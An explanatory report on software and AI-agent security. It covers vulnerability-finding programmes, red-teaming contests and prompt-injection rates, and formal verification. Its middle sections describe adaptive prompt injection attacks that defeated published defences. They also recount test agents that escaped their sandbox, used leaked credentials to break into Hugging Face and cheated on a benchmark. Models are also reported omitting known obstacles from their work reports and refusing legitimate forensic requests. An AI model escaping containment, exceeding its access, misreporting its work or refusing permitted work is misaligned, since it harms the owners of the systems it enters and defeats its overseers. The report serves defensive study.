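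Google reduced memory-safety flaws in Android without rewriting most of the old code. Flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them, and Google calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Most of the risk was therefore in code that programmers had yet to write. In 2025 Google estimated that Android's Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, against about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. But it would have to be off by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion that the Rust code has far fewer of these flaws.

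A simple model shows how fixing flaws one at a time differs from preventing them. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws to a product every year, and each year the company finds and fixes 20% of those already there. The number of flaws levels off at 500, where the company fixes 100 a year and programmers add 100. If the company doubles its search effort and fixes 40% a year, the number falls towards 250 and stays there as long as the company keeps paying for the extra effort. If it instead switches to a programming language in which programmers add only 10 flaws a year, the number falls towards 50 with no extra searching. Switching languages reduces flaws more slowly at first but catches up after about two years. After five years, about 200 flaws remain, compared with about 270 under the doubled search.

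Removing a class of flaw also deprives attackers of techniques they can reuse. A team that knows how to exploit one memory-safety flaw can usually adapt the technique to another, so fixing a single flaw removes only one target.

Each class of vulnerability needs its own remedy. React2Shell was in JavaScript, which is memory-safe, and no programming language would have stopped Jia Tan from putting a backdoor in XZ Utils. Prepared statements prevent SQL injection roughly as Rust prevents memory errors, but only in programs that use them. Nobody has an equivalent defense against prompt injection that leaves an agent fully useful.

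### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company had not released it to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic announced about 150 more members, including power, water and healthcare organisations, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

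Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects, and it publishes running totals for that search. The table gives the figures Anthropic (2026) posted on 2 November, with definitions partly from its *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone checks it |
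| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, including duplicates and ones the maintainers may choose not to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after review and 3,225 sent directly, which may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which the maintainers have replied |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws with a released fix, which users may not have installed |

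The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidate flaws they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates still awaiting review, because Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious. Even at a much lower rate, thousands of the unreviewed candidates are probably real flaws.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a mailing list for open-source security, gave the totals on 22 May as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Over the next five months the patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

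In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May figures. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had patches and that "there's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to take its word, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number: most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers normally get before details are published, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have now passed for most of the flaws reported in May, so the first explanation no longer covers them. Evidence from outside the company supports the third. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards for bug reports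 after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) gives Stenberg's estimate that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic has a decent reason for withholding details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a digital fingerprint so outsiders can later confirm that it did not alter the description. The fingerprint does not show that the flaw is real or serious, and for now outsiders have to take most of the totals on trust.

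Where outsiders can check, the results are mixed. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity found 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard, and called the programme's results damning. The 217 is probably an undercount, because Garrity's search of public records found 442 CVE entries attributable to Anthropic, and developers usually publish an entry when they have a fix. Garrity also objects that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442. That is weak evidence against the programme, since the purpose of finding flaws first is to prevent attackers from using them.

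The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Stenberg received 45 reports about curl from Anthropic and had reviewed 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may have more to find, but the 94.2% figure does not describe every batch of reports.

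The flaws are nonetheless real. One, in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Flaws also get fixed much faster when the people who receive the reports are paid to act on them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. AI has made flaws easier to find, but it still takes people time to check a report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get thousands of owners to install it.

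### Attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers have cheap AI too. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described AI-assisted attacks the agency had been seeing since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes its officials on "a marked rise" in these attacks across several sectors. The attackers use software that connects AI models to hacking tools, most of it written for security teams to test their own defences. They run it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The software rapidly probes all of a victim's internet-facing systems, and the results have ranged from outages to compromised systems.

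Johnson also describes an attack, studied by the security firm CrowdStrike, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attackers named the target and asked the AI to find a way in, without suggesting where or how to look. Within 90 minutes, it had found and exploited an SQL injection vulnerability, a type of flaw that prepared statements prevent.

The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI is "reducing the margin for error" for organisations that neglect the basics. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the tools mostly try default or leaked passwords and look for misconfigured services, rather than using catalogued vulnerabilities. A bad password has no CVE number, so counts of CVEs miss it. In 2017 anyone could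 enter a sensitive system at the credit agency Equifax by typing "admin" as both the username and the password. An owner with a password like that could install every patch on the day it came out and still be exposed.

The agency's officials thought that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen, though the victims have had the same advice for years. The NCSC's latest annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) lists these as flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote services. An attacker that never gets tired will find whichever of these the owner has neglected. But its persistence also creates a lot of detectable activity, which gives defenders who keep good logs a better chance of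 noticing.

Rushed software updates can cause outages. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes a string of outages in autumn 2026 to organisations hurrying out updates to stay ahead of AI-driven attacks. The outages affected banks, Microsoft services and US air traffic control.

### What a clean record can prove

When a system has run for years without trouble, how much that proves depends on what could have gone wrong and how often it could have happened.

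Suppose a system fails on a randomly chosen request with probability p. It gets through n independent requests without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers can ask how large p could be before such a run became a 1-in-20 stroke of luck. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 requests without a single failure. To claim 1 in a million they need 3 million.

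Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that testing alone quickly becomes impractical as the required reliability rises. The usual target for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The paper also calculated the chance of future success from a clean record alone. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. After one year without failure, the chance of a second is 50%, and the chance of ten more is about 9%. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as the way the system was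 built or a mathematical proof.

Strictly, these counts also restart whenever the software changes. Engineers reasonably carry some confidence from one version to the next, but no version of a product with weekly security patches builds up a long record.

A clean record, like a test on random requests, puts no bound on how often a system fails when an attacker chooses the requests. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, was triggered by heartbeat messages that gave a false length. Ordinary browsers gave the true length, so two years of normal traffic, however heavy, could not have exposed it. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing described a similar case in FFmpeg, a program that handles video. Automated testing tools had run one line of its code five million times without detecting a flaw there, which Mythos later found. Although the flaw was present throughout, five million clean runs,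 treated as random trials, would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1.7 million with 95% confidence.

Failed attacks are better evidence of security than ordinary use, but only against attackers no more capable than those who tried. Mozilla searched one version of Firefox for vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6. Two releases later, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by a newer model, more than ten times as many as the older model had found. The older model's search was far from complete, and a system that survives an attack by today's best model may likewise be vulnerable to the next one.

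Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 80 are probably about 40% of all the flaws, which makes the total about 200. Together the teams found 140, leaving about 60. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. For software, the estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, leaving harder ones that a patient attacker can find.

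The rarity of serious attacks may also reflect attackers' choices more than the strength of the defences. The Center for AI Safety argues that power grids, water systems and ports have mostly escaped serious attack because the states able to carry one out have held back, which it calls a "cyberattack overhang". If that is right, decades without a disaster are evidence about the intentions of a few governments, but weak evidence about what would happen once many more people could carry out such attacks.

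## The security record of deployed AI systems

AI agents have been in wide use for only a couple of years, so their security record is much shorter than that of web servers or phones. The most informative evidence comes from events where organisers paid people to attack the agents.

### Two large tests in 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public contest of this kind, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor and judge. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. The contest had 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules and something the agent must not do, such as showing one patient another's medical records or buying a gun for a customer identified as 14. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking.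 An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. Counted by session, which could include several attempts, the success rate was 12.7%. Contestants who hid instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for those who typed to the agent directly. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Every model eventually broke every type of rule that contestants tested it on. Because the contest measured how well the models kept to their rules, it does not show what a reference monitor outside the model would have stopped.

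The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. One try made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten tries raised the figure to nearly 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because every attack on the list had already succeeded at least once. The attacks also transferred well between models, which is more worrying. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and one template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on one Google model and 33% on one of Meta's. Companies using related models are therefore likely to share flaws, so one attack could work against many of them.

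Developers can add defences to a model, and many published defences did very well in their inventors' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

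The new attacks did better because they adapted. In one method, a program repeatedly proposes hostile messages, scores how close each came to working, keeps the best and has a language model vary them. One of the defences, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model keeps following it. A fixed list of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful message presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request did not help. In a separate contest with more than 500 entrants, people found 178 successful attacks on prompt sandwiching.

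Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model's weights. Many criminals have neither. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence that can be broken in a day on rented chips is not secure in the sense that good encryption is, which seems right for a hospital or a bank. A less attractive target may be unlikely to be attacked at all, even if attacks succeed 95% of the time in the laboratory. The twelve defences tested also did not include designs such as CaMeL, which limit what a hijacked agent can do.

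### Hijacking rates in the developers' own reports

Developers now publish some of these measurements in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat took its figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. A buyer who knew only the first result would have badly underestimated the second product's vulnerability.

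Two months later, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reported much better figures on the benchmark that grew out of the 2025 contest. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview, whose rate stayed near zero even with 100 attempts. The contest's organisers had found little connection between a model's abilities and its resistance to attack, so such a large improvement probably came more from deliberate training than from general progress. But the benchmark began as a collection of attacks that worked in spring 2025, and a developer's newest model should do well against old attacks, as the twelve broken defences had.

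Results from the second half of 2026 are mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers addressed it directly, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, the same pattern as in the contest. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as its most robust yet on an outside benchmark of hidden instructions. In November, OpenAI reported a decline on a related measure, resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts by users themselves to get a model to break its developer's rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's card as saying that the company changed what the two models refuse after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Resistance to attack can evidently fall from one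 release to the next, so a customer cannot assume that a newer model is safer.

These cards can't be used to rank the companies, because each company chooses its own tests, tools and number of attempts. Developers also acknowledge that a low rate is limited evidence. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note about its tests for misbehaviour, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

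### Why the rate per attempt misleads

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at 69 attempts.

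| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting an attack's success rate per attempt by a factor of ten means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps against a person typing messages, but much less against a program that sends thousands.

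Real attempts are not independent. If they were, the 17.8% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.6 would imply at least one success about 86% of the time within ten tries, and almost always within 200. According to VentureBeat, the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. Some of the test cases must have been easy to break and others very hard, so most of the later attempts went into cases that were unlikely to break. Assuming independence overstates the danger when attempts repeat the same idea against the same obstacle, and understates it when the attacker learns from each failure, as the programs and people in the adaptive tests did.

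Owners can also limit retries. If an email system blocks a sender after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1% success rate has about a 5% chance of getting through from that address. But anyone can buy the same assistant and practise on it in private. The target's owner may see only the final attempt, after 99 failed ones on the attacker's own account. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims, since those who only want money may not care whose assistant they hijack. A message that works 0.1% of the time would hijack about 100 assistants if sent to 100,000 inboxes.

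### Four incidents

Attack success rates in laboratory tests show what attackers could do, while the incidents of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what has gone wrong in deployed systems. Several of those incidents did not require deceptive language.

In January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek was becoming famous for its chatbot, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and a visitor could have changed the data as well as read it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz had found it with a routine scan of DeepSeek's public addresses, so others may well have found it too, but nobody has shown publicly whether they did.

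In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw specific to AI, which it called EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a flagship Microsoft product that reads a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering the employee's question, it could send private data out of the company without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said that no customer had suffered an attack. Because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, it fixed the flaw for every customer at once, which React's developers could not do.

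OpenClaw is a free personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and chat apps. It became very popular in January 2026. Within weeks, researchers reported a flaw that let an attacker take control of the agent if its owner visited a malicious web page, and the developers released a fix. Around the same time, the firm Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons users had shared for the agent and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious, many of them built to steal passwords. The consequences for users are largely unknown, because someone whose passwords are stolen from a home computer has nobody to report the theft to and may never connect it with the agent.

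Developers can be careless about downloads too. In May 2026 someone put a fake OpenAI project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where it topped the list of trending projects. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that 244,000 users received its password-stealing program. If that figure counts downloads, probably far fewer people were infected, because automated systems download popular projects repeatedly. Hugging Face removed the project after the security firm HiddenLayer reported it. The site scans projects for malicious code, but this one gave the scanner little to find because it fetched the harmful part from elsewhere only when somebody ran it.

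### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Two months later, Hugging Face was itself the victim. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. To see their full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of what followed, was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI ran many copies of each as agents in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the open internet.

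According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, an ordinary product for storing and distributing software packages. They then used login credentials that people had left exposed online to enter Hugging Face, where they expected to find material to help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator access to some of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one machine to control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

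The agents did less damage than their access allowed. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that they opened no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models that other companies download. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered achieved nothing, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that whenever the agent tried a destructive command on the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An intruder who wanted to do harm could have used the same access to run those commands for real.

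OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover this did not come until 19 July. By then the victim, Hugging Face, had already published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, which described an attack by an autonomous system of unknown origin. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It connected the two investigations on 20 July and announced the incident on 21 July.

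Staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same kind of test, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory and knocked it out, investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents got out again the next day.

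The test itself seems to have encouraged the behaviour. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to each other. When a model trained to be persistent had no honest way to solve a task, it looked for a dishonest one.

OpenAI shut down the prototype and stopped training it. It reduced the routes from its research machines to the internet, isolated risky agents more strongly with two independent layers of network controls, and removed Artifactory from that environment. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if a monitor raises a severe alarm and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company calculates that this monitoring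 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the calculation was made with knowledge of what the break-in looked like, and the next one may look different.

Outside experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says it had not, since it had a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits because the agent's behaviour went so far beyond what OpenAI intended. Neither thinks the model had developed malicious aims. Stephen Casper of Harvard concluded that OpenAI had not isolated or monitored the agent particularly well.

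The incident is only indirect evidence about GPT-5.6 as customers use it, because the copies in the test lacked the product's safeguards and standing instructions. It is stronger evidence about containment, because the isolation depended on Artifactory, which was not trustworthy. A developer testing a dangerous model in isolation needs the isolation to hold before the test has shown how dangerous the model is.

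When Hugging Face sought help from AI models to analyse the attack, the commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The company used an openly available Chinese model instead.

### What the record leaves out

Counting these news stories cannot give a figure for c, the yearly chance that someone takes over a system. There is no public register of agents in use, and nobody knows what share of hijackings comes to light. Twenty reported hijackings would mean a rate of one in 1,000 if 20,000 agents were in use, and one in a million if 20 million were. If owners noticed and reported only one in 150, as staff did when the US military attacked its own computers in the 1990s, twenty reports would stand for 3,000 hijackings.

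Much of the public record exists because someone chose to disclose it. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, while the company promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* describes a similar request from the victim's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to build better defences. OpenAI did publish a long and fairly unflattering account, but a less prominent company with a less prominent victim might have published nothing. Some reporting is mandatory. Data protection laws cover leaks of personal information, and the European Union and California require the largest AI developers to tell the authorities about certain serious incidents. But these reports are not automatically made public, and a firm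 whose agent forwards a confidential price list to a competitor will often have no duty to tell anyone except perhaps its customers.

Collections of incidents also differ in what they include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is about a product launch. A launch may well be a hazard, but it is not a break-in, so the monitor's total number of entries can't be used as a count of break-ins.

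Software flaws have a common severity scale, on which React2Shell scored 10.0, but there is no accepted way to score an agent's actions. The July incident would rank low by harm to customers and very high by what the agents could have done with their access. It was a security breach for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI, which acknowledges in its report that such behaviour does not fit neatly into either category. This mattered in practice because the people who saw the agents' messages in May and the people responsible for break-ins were looking at different parts of the same problem.

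### Whether breaches change what people do

Weld and Etzioni predicted in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a believable way to make them safe. If they were right, breaches should lead people to ban these systems, restrict them or stop using them.

Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app on 30 January 2025, the day after Wiz published its discovery of an open DeepSeek database, and Australia removed DeepSeek from government devices the following week. Both might have acted without that discovery, since the Italian authority had already begun asking how the company handled personal data and Australia cited national security. The link to security flaws is clearer for OpenClaw. In February 2026 several technology firms, including Meta, limited its use on work computers because of its security problems, and in March Chinese authorities told state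 agencies and banks not to install it. However, some Chinese local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built products on it.

A restriction on an AI model doesn't always mean the model is insecure. Recorded Future notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, limiting foreigners' access to them. A government may restrict a model because it is powerful, and be more eager to use it for the same reason.

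Surveys suggest that people can become warier of AI even as they use it more. The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the countries where the researchers had asked similar questions before ChatGPT appeared, trust had fallen and use had risen. The survey predates the incidents described here and covered AI in general, so it is not evidence that any breach caused the fall.

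Companies have kept adopting agents despite breaches. Higgins wrote in IT Brew in December 2026 that businesses' use of agents had risen sharply over the year and that security staff were struggling to keep up. The article's example of a new risk is Muse, an agent app from Meta. Meta was one of the firms that had limited OpenClaw on work computers.

Rising use does not show that people feel safe. Suppose a user expects an agent to be worth $200 a year and thinks a hijacking would cost $1,000. Using the agent makes sense as long as the user puts the yearly chance of a hijacking below 20%. If news of a breach raised that estimate from 1% to 5%, the user would have lost a lot of confidence but would still sign up. Adoption would fall only among people who were already close to giving up. Many users have probably also never heard of Artifactory or ExploitGym, or see no connection between a laboratory's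 experiment and an app that books restaurants. A week after the disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the disclosure implied.

A breach may lead companies to buy more AI agents even as they lose confidence in them. Hugging Face detected its intruder with the help of AI and used another model to reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. Nidhi Aggarwal, a former executive at the security company HackerOne, told Higgins that companies cannot secure their systems without AI but do not know how to adopt agents safely.

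The developers, who know most about what went wrong, have changed their behaviour most clearly. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that OpenAI paused some model development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor the results. The pause did not delay its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for long. OpenAI launched it on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in, initially to a limited group of customers. The company warned that Astra was more likely to disguise its reasoning, and Bensinger describes OpenAI as scrambling to win business customers back from Anthropic.

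Later that month, OpenAI did cancel the release of a model, Astra 6.1, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which cites the news agency AFP. The model did not reliably stay within its permissions or tell users accurately enough what work it had done, the article reports. It also says agents built on OpenAI's models had entered US government websites and an Australian health statistics portal without authorisation. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

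## Mathematical proof as a ground for confidence

Automated tests ran one line of FFmpeg five million times without exposing the flaw in it, because they tried only some of the possible inputs. A mathematical proof can cover every input. In formal verification, people write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do or must never do. A computer then checks a proof that, under certain assumptions, the program meets the specification.

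Take a function that adds up a list of n numbers, which have positions 0 to n − 1. The function starts with i = 0. As long as i is less than n, it adds the number at position i to the total and then increases i by 1. The specification is that it never reads outside the list, and the proof has three steps:

1. At the start i is 0, so it is not negative.
2. Each round only increases i, so it never becomes negative.
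3. The function reads position i only after checking that i is less than n, so every position it reads is between 0 and n − 1.

The proof covers lists of every length, including those nobody has tested. If the programmer writes "at most n" instead of "less than n", step 3 fails, because i can then equal n. A tester could easily miss that mistake, since reading one position too far often does no visible harm.

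The proof assumes that n is the list's true length, that nothing else changes the list while the function runs, and that the chip executes the function correctly. The specification also doesn't require the right total, so a function that returned 0 for every list would meet it.

Proofs about real programs have too many steps for people to check by hand. People write them in languages such as Lean and Isabelle, and a small program checks each step. Checking a proof is simple, even though finding one can take years. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a proof checker with only 300 lines of code. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof, so people can accept one from an AI they don't trust.

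### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the machine, so a flaw in it can defeat every other protection. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel from an Australian research group. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the group proved the code always does what its specification requires, which rules out memory errors like Heartbleed. The group also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may use which resources, and that software in one partition cannot interfere with another if the owner partitions the machine correctly.

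The group also proved that the binary behaves as the source code does. This takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base, because a backdoor like Thompson's would make that proof fail.

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Its original proof, from 2009, had about 200,000 lines according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and Fisher and colleagues give 480,000 for a later version. Writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine. Speed suffered only a little. A standard message between programs takes 227 processor cycles, against 206 on a comparable kernel without a proof.

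If proving 10,000 lines of code correct takes 11 person-years, doing the same for a kernel of 20 million lines would take 22,000 person-years. One study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in these proof methods in 2006, so the job would have occupied all of them for more than four years. Fisher and colleagues therefore advise engineers to verify only the code that protects the rest of the system.

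### Attacks on a verified helicopter

HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this advice against professional hackers, who had the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each attempt, but no physical access to the vehicles. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

Before the researchers changed anything, the hackers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they also quickly got into the computers of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, reached the flight-control computer and took over the entire system. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

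The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and proved that the new code had no memory errors and would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. This time the hackers could not break in. On the helicopter, seL4 kept the critical software in one partition and the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux, in another. The hackers again failed to get in from outside, so DARPA gave them administrator access to the camera's partition. They could wreck the camera software, but they could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA repeated the attack with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

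The quadcopter result does not isolate the effect of the proofs. A careful rewrite that accepts fewer kinds of message would probably have made it much safer even without the proofs, and the first version also lacked some of the old navigation features. The camera test is better evidence, because the attackers were already inside and had to get past the kernel. Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that hackers at the DEF CON conference had failed to break into the quadcopter in a later public test.

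The same layout would suit an AI agent, with the model in the camera's place. But a helicopter can fly without its camera, while the owner of an AI agent wants to act on the model's output, which a partition cannot make correct.

### Proofs written by AI

At the start of 2026, AI could write large programs but rarely proved them correct. AI agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but nobody was verifying it (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*). CompCert, a compiler that researchers did prove correct, took three person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed a language model failing to prove a typical theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of error messages.

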